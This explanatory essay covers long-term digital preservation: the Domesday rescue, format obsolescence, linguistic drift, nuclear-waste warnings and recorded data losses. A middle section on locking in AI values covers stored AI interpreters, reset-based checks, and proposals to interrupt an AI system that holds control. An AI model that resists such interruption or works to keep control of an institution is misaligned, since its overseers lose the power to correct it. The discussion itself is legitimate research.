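In 1986 the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, with a digital survey of Britain. More than a million people contributed, according to *Creative Archiving at Michigan and Leeds* (University of Michigan, 2002). Schools described their neighbourhoods for a Community Disc, which divided the country into blocks of four kilometres by three. A National Disc held statistics, photographs and news articles.

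*Domesday Redux*, an Ariadne article by three people involved in a later rescue, explains that the Domesday discs were LV-ROMs, an unusual kind of videodisc that stored pictures as analogue television and digital data in the channel normally used for sound. Reading them required a special player and a BBC Master microcomputer with several additions, including its own filing-system chip. The package cost about £4,000, more than twice what the team had expected, and few people bought it.

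The University of Michigan says the survey became "essentially unreadable" within a few years. That was true for most people, who had no way to get a player. But in 2002 Britain's National Archives found that two systems still worked, one presented to the Archives' head in 1986 and another at the University of Brighton.

Two groups set out to rescue the survey, but they disagreed about what to save. Researchers on CAMiLEON, a project at the universities of Michigan and Leeds, wanted to reproduce the experience of using the original, including the slight faults in its pictures. They copied data from the discs with a surviving drive and demonstrated an emulator in December 2002. Paul Wheatley, the project manager, told The Independent that emulation could preserve even very complex material, but that time was short.

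The other group wanted the best possible copy of the contents. Adrian Pearce, whose wife had led one of the original survey teams, connected the Brighton system to a PC with a serial cable. Some files took more than 50 hours to download, and the strain soon destroyed the old computer's motherboard, which he replaced. He had no technical documentation, so he worked out the data's structure from the raw bytes, "like an enormous hexadecimal crossword". His new Windows version of the Community Disc took 16 months. Andy Finney, who had produced the original videodiscs, tracked down the master videotapes, the earliest of which were in the project leader's loft. The pictures from these tapes were noticeably better than those on the discs.

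The case is weak evidence that file formats quickly become unreadable. The first obstacle was a rare disc drive, and the National Disc's statistics were mostly plain text with simple labels. Pearce's work also shows that a skilled person can decode an undocumented format. But he had a working original to check his version against, he knew how programmers thought in 1986, and the inventor of the survey's search method had recently published a modern version of it. Nobody in the year 3000 would have those advantages. The rescue came only about 16 years after publication, yet *Ariadne* says it was just in time and too laborious to be a model for routine work.

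Someone also has to look after the rescued copies. The BBC put the Community Disc online in 2011 and closed the site in 2018, leaving a copy in the National Archives' web archive. The Centre for Computing History's *The BBC Domesday System* reports that the museum has three working systems and an online emulation, and that the discs are starting to deteriorate.

### How quickly do formats become unreadable?

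In January 1995, the American computer scientist Jeff Rothenberg warned in *Scientific American* that digital documents could soon become unreadable. He joked that digital information lasts forever or five years, whichever comes first. Software makers at the time often dropped support for old files, and Rosenthal agrees that the worry was understandable after what had happened in earlier decades.

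Rosenthal thinks the web made common file formats less likely to become obsolete. Millions of people publish pages that millions of others have to open, so changing a common format breaks a vast number of existing files. In *The Half-Life of Digital Formats*, Rosenthal (2010) argued that no plausible scenario would make a format obsolete if it had been in wide use since 1995. At a preservation conference that year, he asked whether anyone in the audience had been forced to convert files in a widely used format to keep them legible, and nobody had. *Format obsolescence* (Rosenthal, 2010) concludes that obsolescence is rare and mostly affects uncommon formats, and recommends open-source software and virtual machines over routine conversion.

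In *Is obsolescence overrated?*, Jackson (2010) reported that nobody had yet met Rosenthal's challenge to name a counterexample. Two years later Jackson, then at the British Library, published an analysis of more than 2.5 billion files that web crawlers had collected from UK sites between 1996 and 2010. Most formats stayed in use for much longer than five years, and wide use seemed to keep formats stable. This is good evidence against rapid turnover on the web. But counting the formats people publish doesn't show whether current software displays every old file correctly, and it leaves out files that people never put online.

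Jackson also saw a limit to Rosenthal's argument. In *Format obsolescence and sustainable access* (2011), he said that most of the British Library's items were in formats such as PDF and TIFF, which he did not consider at risk on any timescale he could reasonably predict. But a significant part of the collection was in formats that few people use.

Adobe Flash, which ran many of the web's games and animations, was a harder test. Adobe ended support for it in 2020 and browsers stopped running it, much as Rothenberg feared. Volunteers have since written Ruffle, an open-source emulator that runs many Flash files in modern browsers, which is the kind of solution Rosenthal recommended. The Digital Preservation Coalition notes that Flashpoint, a large volunteer collection of Flash games, depends on one person for its storage.

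Three decades of experience with web formats is too short a record to show whether they will last for centuries. If each of 20 popular formats had a 0.5 percent risk of becoming unreadable every year, there would be about a 5 percent chance that all 20 would be readable after 30 years. Each format would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

### What archivists list as endangered

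The Digital Preservation Coalition's Bit List rates digital materials on five levels, from Lower Risk to Practically Extinct. These are some of the ratings in the 2025 edition.

| Material | Rating | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| PDF documents | Vulnerable | Mostly poor management, since good tools exist |
| Older video files | Endangered | Many formats, some with copy protection |
| Virtual reality | Endangered | Emulators do not yet support it |
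| Documents in a cloud service's own format | Critically Endangered | Users cannot export them in that format |
| Older CDs, DVDs and laserdiscs | Critically Endangered | Failing discs and disappearing players |
| Flash animations and games | Practically Extinct | Browsers no longer run them |
| Rare magnetic disks | Practically Extinct | Very few working drives |

The Coalition did not reassess individual entries for this edition, so the ratings date from a review in 2023 and a lighter check in 2024. It describes the list as an advocacy tool. The ratings reflect experts' judgement of urgency and effort, not measured rates of loss. The Coalition still rates Flash as Practically Extinct, though the entry mentions Ruffle. It says the free FFmpeg software has greatly reduced the technical risk for older video.

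Some of the worst cases involve computers few people remember. Engineers can record the raw magnetic signal from a disk written by an old Wang machine, but the Coalition says nobody will be able to turn such signals back into files without further research.

The US National Archives keeps a preservation plan for each format it handles, 759 of them by mid-2025. According to the National Archives' *Digital Preservation Framework Updates, April* (2025), only one format's risk level changed between April and June that year, and it went down. That fits Rosenthal's view that formats age slowly, though three months is a short time. At the end of 2025 the agency added a plan for Timestamp Reply files, which people use to verify digital signatures (National Archives' *Digital Preservation Framework Updates, October* (2026)). Proving that a record is authentic therefore also depends on being able to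 open the file that contains the proof.

### What safeguard code needs in order to run

Rosenthal's argument gives little reason to expect that safeguard code will still run. A popular picture format survives because many people maintain software that opens it, but a safeguard may be a single program with one user. If the safeguard includes an AI model, the model's weights are useless without the exact calculation that combines them.

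Converting a program to a new language is risky because small differences between languages can change what the program does. For example, integer division of −7 by 2 gives −3 in C but −4 in Python, so a translation that overlooked this difference could give wrong results for negative numbers. Emulation avoids this problem by running the original instructions, but the emulator must match the old processor in every case the program relies on, and processor manuals often leave unusual cases undefined.

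A formally specified machine would be a better basis for running preserved code. Its designers define the effect of every instruction mathematically, so engineers can test a new implementation against the definition or even prove that it conforms. WebAssembly, a virtual machine built into web browsers, has such a definition, although it deliberately leaves a few results open, such as which bits represent an invalid number. Preserved code would have to not depend on those results.

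The program also depends on things outside the processor.

| Dependency | How it can fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries, meaning shared code that the program calls | A missing or newer version behaves differently | Store the exact versions, and everything they depend on |
| Clock | Programs that count seconds since 1970 in a signed 32-bit number run out in January 2038 | Use a larger counter and test it with future dates |
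| Keys | Someone loses a key, or its signature method becomes insecure | Plan replacements before the program needs them |
| Sensors and switches | Nobody makes the old device any more | Write new code to connect a replacement |

An emulator can give an old program a false date to keep it running, but a safeguard that has to act by a deadline needs the real date. An emulator also cannot replace a sensor that measures the physical world. Suppose a program shuts down a machine above 90 °C, and its sensor reports tenths of a degree, so the program acts on any reading above 900. Centuries later, someone installs a sensor that reports whole degrees. At 95 °C the program receives a reading of 95 and does nothing, even though its bits are intact and the emulator is working correctly. The engineer who installs the sensor has to know which units the program expects and test the safeguard with the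 new sensor.

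## Will stored values still mean the same thing to later readers?

The US Constitution, drafted in 1787, requires the federal government to protect every state "against domestic Violence". The drafters meant insurrection or rebellion, but today the phrase means abuse within an intimate relationship. *The Textualist's Dilemma On Social Media* (2016) takes this contrast from the legal scholar Lawrence Solum. A checksum can't detect this change in meaning because the text is still the same.

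Readers can often recover a word's old meaning from the rest of the sentence. *Textualism and linguistic drift* (2024) points out that grammar alone rules out the modern reading of "domestic violence" in the US Constitution, since the clause protects states and a state can't have an abusive partner. "Invasion", which occurs three times in the Constitution, is harder to interpret. In 2024 Texas claimed that the word covered illegal immigration, the federal government disagreed, and grammar doesn't settle the matter.

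### How meanings shift, and how linguists measure it

Speakers often stretch a word to cover something close to its usual meaning. If enough people adopt the new use, children grow up with it, and the old one survives only in old texts and set phrases. In the King James Bible of 1611, "meat" could mean any food, so the "meat offering" consists of flour and oil. "Let" could mean "hinder", almost the opposite of its usual meaning today. A rule written then, "no officer shall let the vote", would have protected voting, but a modern reader would probably take it as a ban on voting.

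Whole words also drop out of use. In the 1950s the linguist Morris Swadesh estimated that a language keeps about 86 percent of a list of 100 basic words over 1,000 years. At that rate, about 22 percent of the list would remain after 10,000 years, but later linguists found that the rate varies too much to be a reliable measure of time.

Linguists measure changes in a word's meaning by comparing the contexts in which people use it. In *Meaning Variation and Data Quality*, Card (2025) collected examples of each term in the US Constitution, taking up to 4,000 from American texts of 1760 to 1800 and up to 4,000 from modern texts. Card hid the term in each example and had a language model suggest the ten most likely replacements. For "domestic violence", the most common suggestions included "invasion" and "insurrection" in the old texts, and "abuse", "rape" and "assault" in the modern ones.

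Card then compared the two sets of replacements using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are a replacement's shares in the two periods and M is their average, the score is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

added up over all the replacements. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two periods have no replacements in common. For example, if the old replacements were half "invasion" and half "violence", and the modern ones half "abuse" and half "violence", the score would be 0.5. "Domestic violence" scored 0.91, and the average for all the Constitution's terms was 0.62. The terms that changed least were nearly all numbers and words for time, so a rule requiring "two-thirds" of the votes should age better than one requiring "broad support".

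These scores exaggerate how much meanings have changed. Legal and popular texts from the same founding period already differed by 0.45 on average. "Captures" scored 0.91 mainly because writers used it as a noun then and use it as a verb now. "Capitation" scored 0.90 because it used to appear in discussions of taxes and now appears in those of medical payments, though in both cases it means a charge per head. The method also detects only the most common sense of a word in each period, so it can miss an older sense that some people still use.

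### Changed words, changed worlds and changed readers

A later reader can misapply a rule even when none of its words have changed.

| What changes | Example | What might help a later reader |
|---|---|---|
| The word | "Domestic violence" comes to mean abuse at home | A dictionary and other texts from the same period |
| The world | Telephones raise a question about searches that the drafters never considered | A record of what the rule was for |
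| The readers | Judges answer the same question differently 39 years later | The reasons for earlier decisions |

The telephone examples concern the Fourth Amendment, which has banned unreasonable searches since 1791. In 1928 the Supreme Court decided that tapping a telephone line was not a search, because the police had not entered anyone's home. In 1967 it decided that recording calls from a public telephone booth was a search. The judges could not have determined which answer was right from a dictionary of 18th-century English, even a perfect one.

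### Warnings for the next 10,000 years

Some of the most careful work on messages to the distant future concerns buried nuclear waste. In 1980 the US Department of Energy set up a Human Interference Task Force to find ways to stop future people from accidentally digging or drilling into the waste. Its report, *Reducing the likelihood of future human activities* (Office of Nuclear Waste Isolation, 1984), discusses permanent markers, widely distributed records and a universal symbol for buried hazards. Using the same symbol at thousands of other hazardous sites would help people remember what it meant. The task force concluded that such measures could greatly reduce the risk, perhaps for thousands of years.

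Symbols can change their meaning too. In medieval paintings of the Crucifixion, a skull and bones at the foot of the cross refer to Adam. The same design later flew on pirate ships and marked bottles of poison, and it now decorates children's clothes.

Thomas Sebeok, who studied signs and communication, wrote a separate report for the project, according to *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025). He suggested that an "atomic priesthood" could use invented legends to keep people away from the waste. He later told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that this was only a fancy term for a self-perpetuating committee, in which each generation would restate the warning for the next. Restating the warning keeps its language current, but each handover can introduce a mistake, as each file conversion can. At 25 years per generation, 10,000 years would take 400 handovers. If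 each had a 99.9 percent chance of success, the warning would have a 67 percent chance of arriving intact, but at 99 percent the chance would be 2 percent. Legends might also preserve people's fear of a place without the reason for it. The task force left the priesthood out of its final report.

*Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes markers designed by two teams of experts for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a waste repository about 650 metres underground in New Mexico. Team A wanted jagged earthworks around an empty centre to make people from any culture uneasy, and pictures of faces showing horror and sickness. It put less trust in pictures that tell a story, because we can recognise the people and animals in cave paintings without knowing what the painters meant. Team B gave such pictures a large role, and wanted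 to draw visitors to a central granite structure that would hold the most detailed information.

Both teams recommended text in several languages, and Team A would leave space for later people to add another. Both also wanted the messages to be truthful. Team B reasoned that readers who found one false statement might not believe the rest.

The teams then estimated how well their own designs would work. These are Team B's estimates for 10,000 years after the repository closes. The last column is the product of the two before it.

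| Technology of the society, compared with the early 1990s | Markers survive | People drilling for water understand surviving markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced | 85% | 99% | 84% |
| Similar | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Less advanced | 40% | 30% | 12% |

Team A's six members each estimated the chance that drillers in a society with similar technology would understand the markers. All of them put it at 95 percent or more after 200 years, but their estimates for 10,000 years ranged from 5 percent, from a materials scientist, to 95 percent, from an architect. Because people who had designed the markers together disagreed so widely, the numbers are little more than informed guesses.

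The planners assumed that people who understood the warning would obey it. Stone tablets on Japan's northeast coast provide a rare real test of that assumption. One in the village of Aneyoshi, put up after a tsunami in 1933, carries a warning not to build below it. The villagers obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their homes. Elsewhere on the coast, many people had built on low ground despite older warning stones.

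### Parallel texts and definitions by example

The teams had good reason to want several languages. The Rosetta Stone carries a decree from 196 BC in Egyptian hieroglyphs, a later Egyptian script and Greek. When French soldiers found it in 1799, nobody had been able to read hieroglyphs for about 1,400 years. But scholars still knew Greek, and Jean-François Champollion, who deciphered the hieroglyphs in the 1820s, also knew Coptic, a late form of Egyptian. Etruscan, a language of ancient Italy, is less well understood. Scholars can pronounce its inscriptions because the alphabet resembles Greek, but they have few parallel texts and don't know what many of the words mean.

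Parallel texts can also disagree from the start. In 1840 Māori chiefs and British officials signed the Treaty of Waitangi. The chiefs gave up sovereignty in the English version, but in the Māori version, which most of them signed, they gave up *kāwanatanga*, roughly "governorship", and kept full authority over their lands. Both texts survive, and New Zealanders still argue about what the two sides agreed to.

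Writers can also define a word by giving examples, though these preserve the clear cases best. Ancient Greek astronomers called Mars, Jupiter and Saturn planets, as astronomers do now. But the Greeks also counted the Sun and the Moon, because these moved against the background of the stars, and did not count the Earth. A later reader who had only the three examples could not tell which definition the Greeks were using. Including examples of what a word does not cover helps to show its limits.

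### What interpretive traditions preserve

Brahmins have passed down the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, by word of mouth for about 3,000 years. They learn to recite the words in patterns that resemble error-correcting codes. In one pattern the words a, b, c become ab, ba, abc, cba, abc, so a mistake in one place doesn't match the repetitions. The sounds have survived remarkably well, but the meanings of some words became obscure. More than 2,000 years ago, the scholar Yaska was already explaining such words in the hymns and arguing with a critic, Kautsa, who thought the hymns had no meaning.

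Jewish scribes likewise preserved the biblical law of "an eye for an eye", while the rabbis of the Talmud ruled that it meant paying compensation. One of their arguments was that the literal penalty could not be applied to a blind man who blinded someone else. Historians disagree about whether courts ever applied the law literally, but both the text and the rabbis' reasons for not reading it literally have survived.

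Courts do something similar when they publish their reasons. A lawyer can trace, decision by decision, how a ban on searching houses came to cover telephone calls. The record lets later readers see how and when judges changed the ban's meaning, but it doesn't stop judges from changing it.

### Keeping the reader as well as the text

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes storing minds, human or AI, to act as an institution's interpreters. The institution would start a fresh copy for each difficult case, so nothing the interpreter learned in earlier cases could change its values. Other AI systems would only have to follow the interpreter's rulings, without each holding its own version of the institution's values.

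Suppose somebody had stored the mind of one of the Constitution's drafters in 1787. A fresh copy would know that "domestic violence" meant rebellion, but anyone questioning it would have to remember that it would understand their words in their 1787 senses too. To decide whether tapping a telephone was a search, the copy would have to learn about telephones, modern police forces and much else, and whoever chose what to teach it could influence its answer.

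Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose giving many copies different summaries of the case, with the evidence and arguments in different orders, and letting them compare conclusions. If the order affects the verdict, something other than the original values is influencing it. Ten arguments can be arranged in 3.6 million orders, so the institution could try only a sample. If 5 percent of the orders changed the verdict, 100 copies with randomly chosen orders would reveal the problem more than 99 percent of the time. If only one in 1,000 did, the test would miss it 90 percent of the time. Reordering also can't show that every summary left out the same fact, although the copies could ask for more information.

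Even if all the copies agree, they may have moved away from the original values in the same way. As a further check, a copy that has learned less could hear an honest summary of a better-informed copy's reasoning and object if that reasoning broke a rule they both started with. But the objection may be wrong. An 18th-century doctor who heard that surgeons now stop a patient's heart for an hour might conclude that surgeons had given up trying not to harm people.

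If the copies can't agree, the institution could choose a safe but imperfect option and avoid the subject in future. At the extreme, it could stop all philosophical and technological progress so that no new questions arose. This could keep incoherent values stable, but only by preventing anyone from discovering that they were incoherent.

### When the concepts no longer fit the world

*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that error correction can make a computer store data and run programs correctly, but can't prevent changes that result from correct processing. An AI system has to keep learning to act competently. If its values are mixed up with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be, learning may change those values.

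The paper also raises the possibility that designers could keep an AI system's goals separate from the rest of its thinking. In an online discussion, a reader asked whether an institution would then need any special measures to keep its values stable. A co-author replied that the institution could simply store the goals in a separate file, protected by redundancy and error correction, which would make most of the paper's section on drift irrelevant. He said he had mostly been imagining systems without that separation.

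A separate file still has to refer to things outside itself. Suppose the file contains an instruction to protect concept number 17, which the system has learned to recognise as "a person". If further learning changes what concept 17 covers, the system's goal changes even though the file doesn't. Freezing the concept prevents this, but then the system can't correct an early mistake about who counts as a person.

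Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) examines an extreme version of this problem, in which a system replaces its whole model of the world. In his example, a system must keep a space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the motion of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that contains no distinct atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

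He proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's, then applying the old goal. A program searches for translations in both directions that make the two models' predictions match as closely as possible, both for what the system will observe and for what each action will do. In his test, a system's old model is a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to be at the right-hand end. Its new model, which corrects the old one, has five squares. The best translation he found matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle square almost equally between the two old middle squares, so the goal was still the right-hand end.

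The same translation would have changed the system's goal if that goal had been to stand on the second square from the left. That square would have kept a value of 1, but the new middle square would have received a value of about 0.5, a preference nobody had specified. If the corridor had turned out to be a ring, it would have had no right-hand end. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

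Some concepts should translate more easily than others. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. In the exact case with two sets of observations, each set alone must reveal the concept's value, and once that value is known, neither set may give any more information about the other. If two newspapers report the same election winner and otherwise print unrelated stories, the winner meets both conditions. But concepts that meet them don't always exist, and nobody has shown that "fairness" or "dignity" meets the conditions.

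*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human values consist of many mostly unspoken responses that evolved at different times and depend on context, so no single utility function (a formula that scores every outcome) can capture them. If so, storing a whole mind would preserve more of those values than a file of goals could. But the argument is about living organisms, and it doesn't rule out engineers building an AI system with separate, explicit goals.

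### What AI developers keep

AI companies already keep both written values and whole models, though not for use thousands of years from now. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have and the reasons for them. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given its explanations and broader intentions. Anthropic expects to revise the document. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, which combines rules for its models with examples of good and bad answers.

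In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them and keep a record of their answers. In its constitution, Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete a model, and says it will try to keep the weights even if the company closes. Anthropic's reasons include research, users' attachment to old models and the possibility that the models' welfare matters.

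These promises come from a company founded in 2021. A stored model can't answer questions without software to run it, and its behaviour may differ from what the constitution describes. But even if a preserved model had no authority to interpret rules, historians could use it to study what people at the time meant by "democracy" or "consent", because it learned from an enormous amount of text written before a certain date.

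### Should the meaning stay fixed?

Supporters of fixed meaning argue that a rule protects nobody if those in power can redefine its words. Suppose a charter bans jailing the government's critics, and officials later decide that "critic" doesn't include anyone who threatens public order. They could then jail critics by calling them threats to public order, without changing the charter's text. People who want a different rule can amend the charter openly, with whatever majority it requires.

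Opponents point out that the people who write rules have faults and blind spots. Nearly half of the delegates who drafted the US Constitution owned slaves, and the document required escaped slaves to be returned. If fresh copies of the delegates had kept the final say over its meaning and amendments, they might well have blocked the abolition of slavery.

Much of the disagreement depends on what people intend to keep constant. In 1790 Congress made whipping a punishment for theft, and a year later the Eighth Amendment banned "cruel and unusual punishments". The amendment allows whipping if it banned only the punishments that people then considered cruel. But if it banned whatever is in fact cruel, later readers can keep the same meaning and still conclude that Congress was wrong about whipping.

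Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their methods could suppress not only accidental drift but also changes that come from reflection and learning, which they hope most institutions would want to allow. They also warn that repeatedly resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that resetting AI systems might too.

To break a harmful lock-in, Formation Research suggests adding random errors to an AI system's weights, designing the system to wear out, or restarting it regularly. The first two could also make a useful system less reliable. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends restarting too, but for keeping values stable. Restarting preserves the values if the system regains control afterward, but Formation Research hopes that other people could use the interruption to take control.

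## How have digital records actually been lost and rescued?

Losses usually involve several of the hazards described so far. On the evening of 26 September 2025, workers in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a fifth-floor server room at the National Information Resources Service, which runs many of the South Korean government's computers. One caught fire, and the fire destroyed the room.

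### The South Korean government's shared drive

When the centre opened in 2005, its batteries were in the basement. It began putting them in server rooms after 2012 and bought its first lithium batteries in 2014, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's official report on the fire, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). A fire at a private data centre in 2022 alerted staff to the danger, and in 2024 they started work on moving the batteries back. The centre's own fire began during this work. The workers had not cut the power properly, according to the Segye Ilbo newspaper's *국정자원 행정시스템 709개 모두 복구*, and police referred 19 people to prosecutors.

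The fire stopped all 709 of the centre's systems and destroyed 96 of them. Restoring the systems took 95 days. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of the 96 had backups. But the centre copied only 62 percent of its systems every day and the rest at the end of each month, according to Hwang in *클라우드 ‘G드라이브’ 전소… 공무원 75만명 업무 자료 다 날아갔다*, so a system in the second group could have lost nearly all of September's data.

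The system without a backup was G-Drive, an online store for officials' work files. Since 2018 the interior ministry had told officials to save all their work there and none on their own PCs. By August 2025 G-Drive held 858 terabytes. A ministry official quoted in Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* said nobody had backed it up because it was large and slow. But a full copy would have fitted on 48 LTO-9 tapes, which hold 18 terabytes each. One tape drive at its full speed of 400 megabytes a second could have written them in 25 days, and after that only new and changed files would have needed copying.

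Reports of how many people lost files in South Korea's government data-center fire differ sixfold. *South Korea's govt data-center fire destroys work files, exposes lack of backup* (Lee, 2025) puts the number at some 750,000, as does the headline of Hwang's article, although the article itself gives about 125,000. The two figures count different groups. All 750,000 national civil servants could have used G-Drive, and about 191,000 of them, at 74 agencies, had registered, according to Segye Ilbo's *국정자원 화재에 ‘중앙행정기관 19만명’ 업무자료 소실*. Asia Business Daily reports that 125,000 actually used it. This is the best count of the people who lost files, and it implies an average loss of about seven gigabytes each.

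The government first said all the files were lost, but some were recovered. Officials' approved documents were also stored in a separate system called Onnara, so the interior ministry expected final reports to survive. An Education Ministry official who was not a computer specialist found a way to recover other files from temporary copies on individual PCs. This worked only because PCs make such copies automatically, regardless of the rules on saving files to them. Yi (2026), in *국정자원 화재 때 자료 복구 아이디어 낸 사무관, 500만원 포상*, reports that every ministry received the method. The Ministry of Personnel Management had kept all its staff's work files on G-Drive. Two of its employees wrote software that recovered five million items in four months, according to Segye Ilbo's *‘국정자원 화재 유실자료’ 되살린 공무원들*. It is unclear what share of the ministry's files this was, or how much of the 858 terabytes was recovered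 across all 74 agencies.

Some of the Daejeon centre's users had seen the danger before the fire. In March 2024 one agency asked for a disaster recovery system for a top-priority service, but the centre refused the next month because it had not yet settled its policy. The Financial News editorial *Backup Activation Delayed Due to Budget Shortage* (2025) blamed a lack of money. A year after the fire, the government said that by mid-2027 it would be copying 121 of the centre's systems to another city in real time, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

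### A script at Kyoto and a server move at MySpace

In December 2021, a backup script on Kyoto University's supercomputer deleted about 77 terabytes of research data, some 34 million files. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied the system, had written the script to clear out old log files as well. The company installed a new version while the old one was still running. The computer read the script a piece at a time, so it started with the old version and continued from partway through the new one. It skipped the line that specified the log folder, and the deletion command ran on the researchers' files.

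The command erased files that nobody had changed for more than ten days. That rule is sensible for logs, but almost everything in an archive has gone unchanged for longer than that. Fourteen research groups lost files, and the university could not restore four of the groups' data from backups.

MySpace, once the largest social network, admitted in March 2019 that it might have lost every photo, video and song that users had uploaded more than three years earlier. It blamed a server migration. Press reports put the loss at about 50 million songs by 14 million artists. Nobody outside the company could check its explanation, and some observers suspected that it had not wanted to pay to move so much old data.

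A group of academics had downloaded about 490,000 of the songs, or about 1 percent of the estimated total, between 2008 and 2010 for a study of music networks. After the loss was reported, they gave their copies to the Internet Archive. Each recovered song is still worth having, but a computer program with only 1 percent of its files would not run. Partial rescues help historians much more than they would help anyone trying to restore safeguard code.

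### NASA's tapes and films

NASA's recordings from the 1960s are mostly analogue, but they show what can happen to stored data over 40 years or more, which is longer than most digital collections have existed.

The television camera on the Apollo 11 mission sent ten pictures a second from the Moon. American television needed 30, so engineers at the tracking stations converted the signal by pointing a second camera at a screen, which blurred the picture. The stations also recorded the original signal on telemetry tapes. In the 2000s, retired engineers searched for those tapes, hoping to make a sharper version. They found a machine that could still play the tapes, but they never found the tapes. NASA concluded in 2009 that it had almost certainly erased and reused them in the 1970s or early 1980s, when it was short of tape. The agency then restored the best broadcast recordings it could find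 in television and government archives, though these lack the detail of the original signal.

The Lunar Orbiter recordings had a better outcome. Five of these spacecraft photographed the Moon in 1966 and 1967 to find landing sites for Apollo, and NASA recorded their signals on about 1,500 tapes. The prints it published at the time showed much less detail than the tapes contained. In the 1980s Nancy Evans, who looked after planetary data at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, refused to let anyone throw the tapes away. Only a rare model of Ampex drive could play them. Evans obtained four that the government was getting rid of and stored them at her home for years.

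In 2007 Dennis Wingo and Keith Cowing, two space enthusiasts with experience in the industry, took over the tapes and drives and set up a workshop in a closed McDonald's at a NASA research centre in California. Their team used parts from several drives to get one working. In November 2008 they released a far sharper version of a famous 1966 picture of the Earth rising over the Moon. The tapes were still readable after more than 40 years. The harder problem was finding spare parts and people who understood the drives.

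The Nimbus weather satellites began photographing the Earth in 1964. Decades later, researchers at the National Snow and Ice Data Center in Colorado learned that a government archive still had the pictures on film. They scanned the film and wrote software to work out which part of the Earth each picture showed. In 2013 Walt Meier, David Gallaher and Garrett Campbell used the pictures to estimate that Antarctic sea ice had covered about 19.7 million square kilometres in September 1964. The continuous satellite record of sea ice starts only in late 1978. The satellites were designed to photograph clouds, so nobody deciding in 1970 whether to keep the film could have known how useful it would become.

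### US federal data in 2025

Owners sometimes remove data on purpose. In late January 2025, US agencies began taking down web pages and datasets to comply with President Trump's orders on gender and diversity. Some of the datasets covered HIV and teenagers' health. *The New York Times* counted more than 8,000 missing pages within days.

Volunteers already had copies of much of this material. A group of libraries has archived federal websites around the end of every presidential term since 2008, and other groups formed in early 2025 to copy datasets before they disappeared. In February, Harvard Law School's library released 16 terabytes of copies, covering more than 311,000 datasets listed on Data.gov, the government's catalogue. The library signed the copies digitally so that users could check them for later changes. Some may be incomplete, since the catalogue often links to another website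 instead of the data. The same month, a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore many of the pages they had removed, and the agencies complied.

The archived copies also exposed changes to data that had never gone offline. In a July 2025 article in *The Lancet*, Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim compared 232 federal health datasets with earlier versions and found substantial changes in 114. In nearly all of these, an agency had replaced the word "gender" with "sex", and only 15 of the changes appeared in the datasets' change logs. If a survey asked people about their gender, relabelling the answers as "sex" makes the data wrong even though the answers haven't changed.

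A rescued copy also stops receiving new data. Volunteers can preserve the results of a health survey, but they can't run the next survey if the agency cancels it.

### When a storage company disappears

Nine PBS, a public television station in St. Louis, paid a company called Open Source Storage to keep more than 50 terabytes of its programmes and records, covering 70 years. Morales (2026), in *PBS broadcaster loses access to 50TB of data*, reports that the station tried to renew its contract in March 2026, got no answer and then lost access. The company's website had vanished. The data was in a building belonging to Iron Mountain, a much larger storage firm that Open Source Storage had used. A Colorado court ruled that the station had a right to its data. Iron Mountain first agreed to hand over the data, then said the data belonged to Open Source Storage. By August the station was suing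 Iron Mountain to stop it from deleting anything.

As far as outsiders know, the entire Nine PBS archive is intact. The station can't access it because the intermediary company stopped providing its service and may have stopped paying its bills.

Customers of a storage company may also find out too late whether it was making backups. After a fire at a Delhi data centre in June 2026, the phone company Matrix Cellular feared it had lost more than 20 years of business data. Its chief executive told Reuters that 20 days had passed without a restored backup, and that he should have had it by then if one existed (*Tata Delhi data centre fire sparks data loss fears; Google Cloud disrupted*, Business Standard).

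### Sorting the losses by cause

The table leaves out the Delhi fire, since it is not yet clear what the centre's customers have lost.

| Cause | Main cause of the loss or danger | Contributing cause |
|---|---|---|
| No second copy | G-Drive | Kyoto, MySpace, Apollo 11 |
| Operator error | Kyoto, MySpace | G-Drive |
| Neglect or lack of money | Apollo 11, Lunar Orbiter, Nimbus, Nine PBS | G-Drive |
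| Deliberate removal | US federal data | Apollo 11 |
| Media decay | None | None |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A fire destroyed G-Drive, but it also destroyed 95 systems that had backups, so G-Drive's data was lost because it had no backup. If MySpace did abandon its old files to save money, that loss belongs under neglect. NASA's staff erased the Apollo tapes on purpose, but they were trying to save tape and probably did not know what was on it.

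Media decay caused none of the eight cases. This agrees with CERN's tests, where most silent corruption came from mistakes in handling data, not from ageing disks. But eight well-documented cases can't show how common each cause is. Decay is slow and usually affects things nobody is looking at, so it rarely produces an event for journalists to report.

### What the rescuers had to work with

Most of the recovered data came from copies made or kept for other reasons. The MySpace songs were research material, the Korean PCs routinely made temporary files, and television companies kept Apollo 11 broadcasts for their own use. The volunteers who copied US federal data, by contrast, expected the loss and prepared for it, and their rescue was the most complete.

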